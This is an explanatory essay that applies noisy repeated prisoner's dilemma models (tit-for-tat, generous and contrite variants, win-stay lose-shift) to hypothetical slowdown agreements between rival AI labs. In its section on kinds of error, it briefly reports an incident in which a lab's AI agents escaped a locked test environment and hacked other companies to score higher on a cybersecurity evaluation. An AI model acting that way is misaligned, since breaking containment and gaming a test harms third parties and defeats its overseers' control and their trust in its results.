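# Misread defections and forgiveness in AI competition between rivals

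## The repeated game and the ways a move can be misread

A misread defection is an act of cooperation that a rival takes for a breach. To defect is to break a shared restraint for one's own gain. Misreading is a risk whenever two parties have each promised to hold back as long as the other does, but neither can watch the other closely. Game theorists study this problem as a repeated prisoner's dilemma with noise, where noise is anything that makes the move one party observes differ from the move the other intended. The same problem recurs in disputes over arms control treaties, and AI developers would face it if they agreed to slow down together.

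Suppose two AI labs agree that for a year neither will train a model above a certain size. In the fourth month, one lab learns that the other has bought a very large batch of chips, but it cannot tell whether they are for serving existing customers or for training a forbidden model. If it waits and the chips are for training, it may lose its position. If it resumes training above the limit and the chips were for customers, it has broken the agreement, and a rival that kept its word now sees a real breach.

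The case is hypothetical. In mid-2026, leading labs and many of their employees called for "pacing", a limit on the speed of frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. But *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown that September, and that the executive who had proposed pacing conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable.

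### The prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table below shows the most commonly used payoffs for the player whose moves label the rows.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

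Robert Axelrod's *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (2000) defines the game by the ordering T > R > P > S. A further condition, R > (S + T)/2, means that two players cannot do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. The condition holds here, since 3 exceeds 2.5. A player scores more by defecting whatever the rival does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the rival defects. But two players who both defect for this reason get 1 each, when they could have had 3.

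AI companies mention the sucker's payoff more than any other part of the table. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, believed a pause by a single lab would change who leads the field without bringing about the wider deliberation the company wanted.

### What counts as cooperating

Cooperation between labs might mean keeping training runs under a limit, delaying a release or finishing safety tests before the next run. Experimenters reduce these options to one choice. In the race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moves a company forward by 1 and has a cost. Unsafe moves it forward by 1.5 and adds to the risk of a setback that wipes out everything the company has earned, including the prize for finishing ahead.

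Such a race is a dilemma only if the risk of a setback is large enough. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works through the arithmetic for the same game. In a single round, two Unsafe companies earn 2 each and two Safe companies earn only 1, so mutual restraint gains them nothing. Over a whole race of nine expected rounds, with the prize split evenly, two companies that always play Safe expect 59 each. Two that always play Unsafe would expect 68 each if no setback could occur. Always playing Safe is better for both once constant Unsafe play carries a setback risk above 9/68, or about 13 percent. Companies that believe the risk is lower have no common interest in a slowdown, so they would lose no joint benefit if one misread the other's signal.

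*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives states a similarly stark choice. A state either pauses work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains, or continues with standard precautions, which in the model carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Real governments have less control over their moves than this suggests. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, notes that factions and bureaucracies can keep a state from carrying out the policy its leaders chose. A government that meant to pause would also need its own companies to comply.

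Oye also notes that the parties may disagree about what counts as a defection. The United States and the Soviet Union held markedly different views of what would violate the terms of détente, their relaxation of tensions in the 1970s. Better observation does not settle this kind of disagreement, because both sides can see the same act and classify it differently. If the labs' agreement limits training runs but does not mention hardware, one lab may regard the chip purchase as plainly permitted and the other as preparation for a breach.

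### Repetition and tit-for-tat

If the players expect to meet again, a player who defects today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. The discount factor, *w*, is a number between 0 and 1, and each round's payoff counts *w* times as much as the previous round's. With *w* = 0.9, unbroken cooperation is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that it makes little mathematical difference whether *w* represents impatience or the probability that the game continues.

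Axelrod suggests that in an arms race, a round lasts as long as a player needs to observe a change in the other's behaviour and put a new choice into effect, perhaps a yearly budget cycle. Slow detection therefore makes cooperation harder even when the players are patient. If a lab needs a year to notice a rival's forbidden training run, the rival gets the temptation payoff for a year before the lab responds.

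The model also assumes that one round doesn't much change the conditions of the next. Oye calls this condition quite restrictive and gives surprise attack as a case that doesn't meet it. AI might be another if one secret training run could secure a permanent lead. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that gaining such an advantage would be so easy, because it may require a very large lead and competitors can steal models or sabotage the leader's work. They leave the question open, and how relevant repeated games are to AI depends a good deal on the answer.

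The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the rival's last observed move. It became famous through two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980. In the first, game theorists submitted programs, and each program played every other hundreds of times. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, which scored highest. It won again in a second, larger tournament whose entrants had all seen the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to four traits. It never defects first, retaliates at once, returns to cooperation as soon as the rival does, and is easy to understand.

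Tit-for-tat has done less well in later tournaments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a close replication in the mid-2000s in which it came fourteenth out of fifty, and stresses that any strategy's score depends on which others enter. In another tournament, where the organiser altered each move with 10 percent probability, tit-for-tat finished sixth of twenty-one, behind a more tolerant rule that retaliates only after two defections in a row.

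Without noise, one can state exactly when tit-for-tat sustains cooperation. Against a rival who plays it, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *w*). Defecting forever brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is no improvement if *w* is at least 1/2. A subtler cheat defects, cooperates through one round of punishment, then defects again, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That sequence is worth 5/(1 − *w*²), and it stops being profitable only when *w* reaches 2/3. Axelrod gives the general rule, which says that no strategy does better against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat itself when

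*w* ≥ max[(T − R)/(T − P), (T − R)/(R − S)].

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/3. If this is the probability that the game continues after each round, the expected length is three rounds, so the requirement is fairly modest. Meeting it does not guarantee cooperation, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by changing alone.

Grim trigger, a harsher strategy, cooperates until the rival's first defection and never cooperates again. With these payoffs, it can sustain cooperation at an even lower *w*, from 1/2. Yet it placed 52nd of 62 entries in the second tournament, the worst result among the 39 programs that never defected first. Axelrod observes that a single mistaken belief that the other side has defected is enough to end its cooperation for good. Permanent retaliation is therefore a poor threat to use against a rival whose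 moves might be misread, even though it is the strongest deterrent in theory.

### Kinds of error

An implementation error occurs when a party means to cooperate but defects instead, and both sides can see the defection. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), a study of cooperation based on reputation, gives lack of resources as one cause. With AI, the cause may be the system under development. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports the incident, along with CEO Sam Altman's statement that it forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. If OpenAI had promised its rivals that it would contain such agents, the rivals would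 have seen a real breach of that promise, even though the company never chose to break it.

Ioannou (2014), in *Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, treats mistakes about one's own action as a further type of error. The same incident is an example. According to Fortune (2026), one of the victims, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's internal testing. Until it made that connection, OpenAI did not know what its own "move" had been.

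In a perception error, the action goes as planned but the rival misreads it. The chip purchase is an example if the chips really were for customers. Perception errors are harder to repair than implementation errors. A party that makes an implementation error can admit the fault and accept a round of punishment, but a party that was misread may not know anything went wrong, so the rival's retaliation looks like an unprovoked attack.

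A perception error may be a false alarm, in which one side sees a defection that didn't happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that wrongly believes its opponent is training the most advanced system yet in a particular data centre and considers firing missiles at the site. A perception error may also be a missed violation, in which one side doesn't detect a real defection in time. For example, a lab might split a forbidden training run among several rented data centres, and its rival might learn of it only when the model appears. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. A lab that treated every large chip order as a breach would miss few violations but would accuse many innocent buyers.

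The effect of a wrong signal also depends on who receives it. All parties see a public signal alike, such as the release of a model whose test scores look too high for the agreed limit. If the suspicion is mistaken, the developer at least knows what its rivals saw and can try to explain the scores. A private signal reaches only one party, and the others do not know what it showed. A chip supplier's confidential tip about a buyer would be private, and the buyer could hardly rebut a tip it had never heard of. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) models private errors by letting each outside observer of an interaction independently mistake cooperation for defection, or the reverse. Two observers can then record the same act in opposite ways, and each will regard the other's response as unjustified.

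### The stag hunt

Some conflicts over restraint lack the temptation to defect against a cooperator that drives the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a player who is sure the other will cooperate prefers to cooperate too. The name comes from a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could leave and catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and hunting stag alone is worth 0. Hunting stag is the better bet only if the partner is more than 75 percent likely to do the same.

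Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applies the stag hunt to disarmament and asks why anyone would give up their first choice, mutual cooperation. A hunter may fear that another hunter has misunderstood the situation, cannot resist chasing a passing rabbit, or distrusts a third member of the party. A hunter who voices such a suspicion makes matters worse, because the others then have a reason to expect that hunter to defect.

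It is unclear whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Axios calls their position a classic prisoner's dilemma because any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat, but slowing alone is also the worst outcome in a stag hunt. The two games differ in what a lab would do if it knew its rivals had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would require several leading labs in several countries to stop on the same terms, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. A lab that would sincerely stop under those conditions has the preferences of a stag hunt player, though a lab in a prisoner's dilemma might say the same thing and then cheat.

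In the model of Roussel and colleagues, whether states race or pause depends mainly on how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be compared with the prize for winning. When states are nearly level and fear a rival's lead more than catastrophe, both race, and the prisoner's dilemma is one case of this. As states come to see losing control as worse, the game can become a stag hunt, where a mutual pause is stable if each side trusts the other to keep it.

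Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move the payoffs in the same direction. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone yields 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1, because of the catastrophic risks, and racing alone to 3, because they doubt that winning brings total dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but the revised game is a borderline case. Against a rival who holds back, both moves now yield 3, while against a rival who races, racing still yields 1 and restraint 0. So in a single round, a party with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still do better to race.

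Misperception undermines cooperation differently in the two games. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each side is tempted to cheat, but the expectation of punishment restrains it. Noise weakens that expectation, because a cheat may go unnoticed and an honest party may be punished anyway. In a stag hunt, misperception makes a side less confident that the other will cooperate. If news of the chip purchase cuts a lab's confidence in its rival from 90 percent to 70, that confidence falls below the 75 percent threshold and racing becomes the lab's best move, even though neither side wanted to race. Proof that the chips serve customers would then be enough to restore restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same proof would clear the rival of this one charge, but the temptation to cheat would remain.

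A party can tolerate more doubt when it has less to lose by trusting wrongly. If the payoff of the deserted stag hunter rises from 0 to 2, the confidence needed to cooperate drops from 75 percent to 50, so a lab that was 70 percent sure of its rival would then keep to the agreement. Jervis makes the same point about states, writing that those that can survive being cheated "need not act at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace." His example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got the weapon first.

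## How one misread move spreads under tit-for-tat

Two labs that both play tit-for-tat cooperate in every round as long as neither makes a mistake. Suppose that in round 2 lab A mistakes lab B's chip purchase for a breach of their agreement. The table shows both labs' moves from there, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

| Round | Lab A | Lab B | Points (A, B) | Misreading at the end of the round |
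|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 | |
| 2 | C | C | 3, 3 | A takes B's C for D |
| 3 | D | C | 5, 0 | |
| 4 | C | D | 0, 5 | |
| 5 | D | C | 5, 0 | |
| 6 | C | D | 0, 5 | B takes A's C for D |
| 7 | D | D | 1, 1 | |
| 8 | D | D | 1, 1 | |
| 9 | D | D | 1, 1 | B takes A's D for C |
| 10 | D | C | 5, 0 | |
| 11 | C | D | 0, 5 | A takes B's D for C |
| 12 | C | C | 3, 3 | |

In round 3 A retaliates for a defection B did not commit. B cooperated in that round, so A cooperates again in round 4, but B now defects in retaliation for A's defection in round 3. Each lab keeps responding to the other's previous move, so the two take turns defecting. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, call the result of such an error a "long vendetta". As far as B can see, A started it by breaking the agreement in round 3.

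In round 7 B should cooperate, but it has misread A's last move and defects as well. From then on both labs see a real defection every round and answer it. If the mistake had instead been A's, taking B's defection in round 6 for cooperation, both would have cooperated in round 7. Once both are defecting, a single misreading only brings back the alternation, as in round 10. Mutual cooperation returns only after a second misreading, in the same round or a later one. The two mistakes that restore cooperation here are both missed violations. Over the twelve rounds each lab earns 27 points, compared with 36 under unbroken cooperation.

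### The four-state chain

Each of the four possible outcomes occurs exactly three times in the twelve rounds. The exact split is particular to this example, but over a long enough game each outcome does occur a quarter of the time on average.

The game between two tit-for-tat players is a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. The states are CC, CD, DC and DD, with A's move first. Let ε be the probability that a player misreads the other's last move. Assume that the two players misread independently, and that each is as likely to take cooperation for defection as the reverse. The chain then moves from the state on the left to the state at the top with these probabilities:

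| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | (1−ε)² | ε(1−ε) | ε(1−ε) | ε² |
| **CD** | ε(1−ε) | ε² | (1−ε)² | ε(1−ε) |
| **DC** | ε(1−ε) | (1−ε)² | ε² | ε(1−ε) |
| **DD** | ε² | ε(1−ε) | ε(1−ε) | (1−ε)² |

The same table describes implementation errors, because the next move is the same whether a player misread the signal or slipped in acting on it.

If ε lies strictly between 0 and 1, every entry is positive, so the players can get from any state to any other. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, point out that the opening move then has no influence on the long-run average. The long-run shares of the four states must reproduce themselves from one round to the next. Suppose each share is one quarter. The share of CC in the next round is then a quarter of the sum of the CC column, and that column adds up to 1, as do the other three. So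 the shares stay at one quarter, whatever the value of ε. The average payoff is

(R + S + T + P)/4 = (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

Following a single move shows why the size of the error rate drops out. A's move in round 1 determines B's move in round 2, which determines A's in round 3, and so on. B's move in round 1 starts a second chain of the same kind. At each step there is a chance ε that the move flips from C to D or from D to C. A low ε makes flips rare, but flips in either direction are equally likely, so after enough rounds each chain is as likely to be at D as at C. The two chains flip independently, so each of the four combinations has a probability of one quarter.

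Almost all of the lost 0.75 points comes from retaliation rather than the errors themselves, and the loss occurs only when both players retaliate. According to the payoff formulas of Imhof and colleagues, two players who always cooperate, apart from slips at a rate of 1 percent, average about 2.99 points, and a tit-for-tat player paired with an unconditional cooperator gets about 3.

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels" and proposed some unconditional generosity as the remedy. Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat. Verifying an article from the 1980s*, restates the finding as a claim that two tit-for-tat players under noise earn what a player choosing at random would earn. Glynatsi confirmed this by simulating matches of 500 turns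 at different noise levels.

The alternation between CD and DC arises only if the players move simultaneously. If they take turns, each move copies the one before it, so a single flip turns both players' moves to D. As Neill (2001) describes in *Optimality Under Noise*, one error produces a string of temptation and sucker's payoffs in the simultaneous game, but a string of punishment payoffs in the turn-taking game. With rare errors, turn-taking players spend about half their time in mutual cooperation and half in mutual defection, for an average payoff of roughly 2. Labs that wait for each other's announcements before deciding would be closer to the turn-taking game.

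### How long the collapse takes

The average payoff is 3 when there is no noise, but any amount of noise eventually lowers it to 2.25. Less noise delays the drop but doesn't make it smaller, so the full jump between no noise and very little noise appears only in an infinitely long game.

If each player misreads 1 percent of moves, the chance of at least one error in a round is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent, so the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average. A ten-round contest passes without any error 82 percent of the time. The chain also gives the expected payoff after *n* opportunities for misreading:

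2.25 + (1−2ε)ⁿ − (1−2ε)²ⁿ/4.

A player's expected payoff per round starts at 3 and falls towards 2.25. If the chance of misreading each move, ε, is 1 percent, the player averages 2.95 per round over the first 10 rounds, 2.62 over 100 and 2.29 over 1,000.

An average wait of 50 rounds is more reassuring if rounds are long. If a round is a yearly budget cycle, as Axelrod suggested for arms races, 50 rounds is longer than most agreements last. If labs review each other's conduct every month, the first error comes after about four years on average. A 1 percent error rate is also low for evidence as ambiguous as a chip purchase. At 10 percent, the average wait is only five rounds.

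Even when errors are frequent, two tit-for-tat players lose less to them in a short game than in an endless one. *It's Payback Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2022) calculates payoffs for games that last eight rounds on average. In one version, a cooperative move takes from the player a quarter of what it gives the other, and two error-free cooperators expect 48 points each. Two tit-for-tat players expect 35.2 points each if one move in sixteen is an error, and 30.6 if one in eight is. They lose a little over a quarter of the gains from cooperation at the lower error rate and a little over a third at the higher, whereas in an endless game they would lose half.

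### Permanent retaliation

Grim trigger, which never cooperates again after one observed defection, does worse than tit-for-tat. If two players both use it and A misreads one cooperative move, A defects. B sees a real defection and stops cooperating too. Both then defect permanently, whatever they see or misread later. At a 1 percent error rate, half of all such pairs have their first misreading within 35 rounds. In the long run, each player averages 1 point per round, less than half of what noisy tit-for-tat players get.

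In the games that Bigoni and colleagues analyse, two grim players expect 25.7 points at the lower error rate and 19.6 at the higher one, well below tit-for-tat in both cases. The gap widens in longer games. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013), strategies played 100 rounds of a turn-taking game with a 5 percent error rate. Two unconditional cooperators earned 190 points each, two tit-for-tat players earned 104.5, and two grim players earned 28.1.

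Harsh retaliation can look successful when judged against one rival at a time. Ioannou describes a noisy tournament of thirteen strategies, which Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) reported in *When in Doubt*. Tit-for-tat came eighth. VIGILANT, which retaliated sharply whenever it inferred anything less than full cooperation, came last even though it outscored every partner it met. A government or company that judges its policy by whether it is ahead of its rival could likewise win each contest while doing badly overall.

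### Rivals who do not copy exactly

An obvious objection is that no real government or company copies its rival's last move mechanically. Doing so would also be against its interest. A lab whose turn it is to retaliate in the alternating phase can either do so and receive 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or let the defection pass and restore steady cooperation at once. When *w* exceeds 2/3, steady cooperation is worth more, so a patient lab that understood what was happening would end the feud.

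The evidence on whether people follow tit-for-tat is mixed. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment with human and AI players, those who announced tit-for-tat before a game followed it in 96 percent of rounds. But Bigoni and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with noise and classified at most 14 percent of participants in any noisy treatment as tit-for-tat players, once they allowed for a similar rule that ends the punishment after one repayment. One strict tit-for-tat player may be enough to do damage, since Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that noise reduced people's cooperation when their partner played that way.

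*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) describes a player by *p*, the chance of cooperating after the other cooperated, and *q*, the chance of cooperating after the other defected. The difference, *r* = *p* − *q*, is the player's degree of reciprocity, which is 1 for strict tit-for-tat and lower when the copying is looser. A defection lowers the rival's chance of cooperating in the next round by *r*, which lowers the first player's chance in the round after that by *r*², and so on. One mistaken defection therefore leads to 1/(1 − *r*) defections in total, counting the first. The total is two when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9, and it has no limit when *r* is 1.

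For two players with the same *p* and *q*, the lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* give the long-run share of cooperative moves as

*q*/(1 − *p* + *q*).

Strict tit-for-tat with symmetric noise has *p* = 1 − ε and *q* = ε, so the share of cooperative moves is one half for any ε. If players instead cooperate after 99 percent of cooperative moves and 10 percent of defections, the share rises to 91 percent and the average payoff to 2.90. So the sudden collapse at tiny error rates occurs only with exact copying. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports a similar contrast in evolving populations. When players follow fixed rules based on the other's last move, repetition stops favouring cooperation as soon as there is any error, but when they respond with probabilities, the advantage shrinks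 gradually.

Despite this objection, rivals who mostly answer in kind will turn each misreading into several real defections, even if the retaliation eventually ends. They may also be less forgiving than tit-for-tat, particularly if they take a defection as proof of hostile motives. If each cooperates after only 95 percent of the other's cooperative moves and 1 percent of its defections, the share of cooperative moves eventually drops to one sixth.

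Real misreadings are also probably correlated from round to round, although the chain treats them as independent. A chip purchase that looks suspicious in April will probably still look suspicious in May. If A misreads B twice in a row, A's second unjustified defection falls in the same round as B's retaliation for the first, and the labs go straight from mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

False alarms and missed violations are unlikely to be equally common. If two strict tit-for-tat players have a false alarm rate (1 − *p*) and a missed violation rate (*q*) of 1 percent each, half of all moves are cooperative. If better monitoring cuts missed violations to 0.25 percent but doesn't change false alarms, the share falls to 20 percent and the average payoff falls from 2.25 to 1.56. This happens because only a missed violation can interrupt the retaliation between two honest parties who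 never let a defection pass on purpose. The calculation leaves out the main benefit of such monitoring, deterring deliberate cheating.

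## Strategies that forgive, and how much forgiveness is safe

A feud between two strict tit-for-tat players ends only if one of them happens to miss a defection. Generous tit-for-tat deliberately forgives some defections. It always cooperates after it sees cooperation, and it cooperates with a fixed probability, *g*, after it sees a defection. Raising *g* shortens feuds but weakens the penalty for cheating, which limits how generous a lab can safely be.

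### What generosity repairs

Suppose two labs both play generous tit-for-tat, and each misreads 5 percent of the other's moves, in either direction. After a cooperative move, a lab cooperates if it reads the move correctly, or if it misreads the move and forgives. After a defection, it cooperates if it misreads the move, or if it reads the move correctly and forgives. With ε again as the chance of a misreading, the two probabilities are

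*p* = (1 − ε) + ε*g* and *q* = ε + (1 − ε)*g*.

The long-run share of cooperative moves is *q*/(1 − *p* + *q*), as before, which here becomes

[ε + (1 − ε)*g*] / [2ε(1 − *g*) + *g*].

| *g* | *p* | *q* | Share of cooperative moves | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict tit-for-tat) | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.050/0.100 = 50% | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.955 | 0.145 | 0.145/0.190 = 76% | 2.71 |
| 1/3 | 0.967 | 0.367 | 0.367/0.400 = 92% | 2.91 |

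Forgiving one in ten observed defections recovers about three fifths of the points that strict tit-for-tat loses to misreadings. For any fixed forgiveness rate *g* above zero, the share of cooperative moves approaches 100 percent as misreadings become rarer.

### The generosity bound

A patient rival that knows *g* might defect once and then return to cooperation. It gains T − R, or 2 points, from the defection. In the next round the generous lab retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, and the rival then gets S instead of R, losing 3 points. The defection brings no net gain on average if T − R is at most (1 − *g*)(R − S), or equivalently if *g* is at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

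The rival might instead defect in every round. The generous lab then cooperates in a share *g* of the rounds, so the rival averages *g*T + (1 − *g*)P. This is no better than R if *g* is at most (R − P)/(T − P). Generosity has to pass both tests, so its largest safe value is

*g* = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

With the standard payoffs the two terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so a lab can forgive at most one defection in three. Boerlijst and colleagues use the same value when they describe generous tit-for-tat as reciprocating only two thirds of defections. If the temptation to cheat, T, rises from 5 to 5.5, the bound drops from 1/3 to 1/6. A lab will rarely know exactly how much its rival would gain from a breach.

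A lab should also stay somewhat below the bound. At exactly 1/3, a rival that defects every other round averages 3 points, the same as from steady cooperation, so it has no reason to prefer one over the other. The generous lab, however, averages only 2.17 against such a rival.

Impatience lowers the bound, because the gain from a defection comes one round before the punishment. With a discount factor *w*, the first term becomes

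1 − (T − R)/[*w*(R − S)],

which is about 0.26 at *w* = 0.9 and zero at *w* = 2/3. The second term becomes 1 − (T − R)/[*w*(T − P)], or 0.44 at *w* = 0.9, so the first still sets the limit. Zero generosity is strict tit-for-tat, and 2/3 is the threshold Axelrod gave for it. If *w* is the probability that the game continues, an agreement that both labs expect to last three review periods leaves no room for generosity at all.

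Misreadings lower the bound further, since a cheat sometimes escapes notice and an honest rival sometimes suffers retaliation anyway. With the standard payoffs, a defection gains the rival 2 points if the generous lab cooperates in that round and 1 point if it defects, or 1 + *p* on average when the rival cooperated in the round before. The defection also cuts the lab's chance of cooperating in the next round from *p* to *q*, which costs the rival 3(*p* − *q*). Steady cooperation is the rival's best reply only if

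1 + *p* ≤ 3*w*(*p* − *q*).

When the lab misreads 5 percent of moves, the largest safe *g* is about 0.27 against a fully patient rival and 0.19 against one with *w* = 0.9. Two labs that both used 0.27 would cooperate 89 percent of the time, and two that both used 0.19 would cooperate 85 percent of the time. When the lab misreads 20 percent of moves, the safe level is zero even against a fully patient rival. Labs that often misread each other therefore need more generosity, but less of it is safe. In *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Bendor (1993) found a more general version of this result, a sharp trade-off under imperfect monitoring between how cooperative a strategy is and how hard it is to exploit.

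### Tit-for-two-tats

Tit-for-two-tats is a lenient strategy that retaliates only after two defections in a row. If lab A mistakes one of lab B's cooperative moves for a defection, A keeps cooperating. If A makes that mistake twice in a row, it defects once. B ignores that single defection, and A resumes cooperating when it sees B cooperate. A lab that misreads 5 percent of moves will have its first false alarm after 20 rounds on average, but its first pair of consecutive false alarms only after 420.

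The second figure holds only if misreadings are independent, but a lab could count one suspicious chip purchase as a defection at two reviews in a row. It could avoid this mistake by requiring the second sign of defection to come from a different source.

A predictable allowance is also easy to exploit. A rival that defects every other round never faces retaliation and averages 4 points, while the lenient lab averages 1.5. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, recount that John Maynard Smith entered tit-for-two-tats in Axelrod's second tournament, where it lost to the program TESTER, which could defect on every other move. When Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play a noisy game, lenient strategies were among the successful ones, so human opponents may exploit leniency less often.

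### Contrite tit-for-tat

Contrite tit-for-tat cooperates unless provoked, and whether it is provoked depends on who is in the wrong. Boerlijst and colleagues describe this using each player's "standing". A player is provoked if, in the previous round, it was in good standing and its rival was not. A player who cooperates, or who defects when provoked, is in good standing. Any other defection puts a player in bad standing.

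The table below compares the effects of a slip and a misreading in round 2. In the slip, A defects by mistake and both labs know it. In the misreading, A takes B's cooperation for a defection.

| Round | A after a slip | B after a slip | A after a misreading | B after a misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | C |
| 2 | D | C | C | C |
| 3 | C | D | D | C |
| 4 | C | C | C | D |
| 5 | C | C | D | C |
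| 6 | C | C | C | D |

After the slip, A accepts one round of punishment without retaliating. B's defection was justified, so both labs are in good standing by round 4. After the misreading, A believes its defection in round 3 was justified. B sees an unprovoked breach and retaliates, and A takes the retaliation for a second offence. Each lab considers itself the injured party, so neither shows contrition. The average payoff is 2.5 until another error occurs, no better than in the alternating phase of tit-for-tat.

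If slips are the only errors, contrition does very well. Boerlijst and colleagues ran 100 simulations with rare slips and a high temptation payoff of 5.5, each starting from a population of unconditional defectors. Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants took over in 79 of them. But rival AI developers learn about each other mostly from purchases, releases and public statements, so misreadings are probably their main problem.

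Contrition would suit a case like the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, but only once the company knew it was responsible. Au and Nau make the same point about tournaments in which programs cannot detect whether noise has altered their own moves.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0, so it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round.

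Suppose A misreads B's cooperation in round 2 as defection. A thinks it has received the sucker's payoff, so it switches to defection in round 3. B cooperates in that round and actually receives the sucker's payoff, so it switches too. In round 4 both defect and get 1 point each, so both switch back to cooperation in round 5. The misreading leaves B 5 points worse off and A no worse off. The labs can return to cooperation without agreeing about who was at fault. If each misreads 5 percent of moves, 86 percent of their moves are cooperative in the long run.

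Pavlov does badly against a rival that never cooperates. It alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the rival alternates between 5 points and 1 and averages 3, as much as an honest partner would. Boerlijst and colleagues show that Pavlov is stable only if T + *w*P < R + *w*R. With the standard payoffs, *w* would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. If the temptation payoff were 4, any *w* above 1/2 would be enough. Pavlov also takes advantage of unconditional cooperators. If it defects by mistake and goes unpunished, it keeps defecting because defection earned it more points.

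These weaknesses may explain why studies disagree about win-stay, lose-shift. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) reported that the strategy did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations, but later tournament work found that it was not robust.

Boerlijst and colleagues propose a stricter version, Prudent Pavlov, which usually goes through two rounds of mutual defection before cooperating again. A permanent defector then gets 5, 1 and 1 in turn, an average of 2.33. With the standard payoffs, the strategy is stable if *w* is above about 0.62. It also recovers from misreadings, though each one adds an extra round of mutual defection.

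For each strategy, the next table shows how well two players using it cooperate when 5 percent of moves are misread, and how much a persistent cheat could earn against it without noise or discounting. By comparison, a rival that cooperated honestly would earn 3 points per round.

| Strategy | Cooperative moves | Rival's cheating pattern | Rival's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | Defects every other round | 2.5 |
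| Generous tit-for-tat, *g* = 0.1 | 76% | Defects every other round | 2.65 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 86% | Always defects | 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, *g* = 1/3 | 92% | Defects every other round | 3 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Over 99% | Defects every other round | 4 |

Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, also found that the most forgiving strategies tend to perform best under noise but are easier to exploit. Stability was easier to achieve when the payoffs favoured cooperation more strongly. Rivals could therefore forgive more safely if they first reduced what either side would gain from a breach.

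### Noisy tournaments

Bendor and colleagues ran a tournament of thirteen strategies. The effective ones were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did. VIGILANT, a harsh strategy, came last, probably because it provoked retaliation that left both sides with little.

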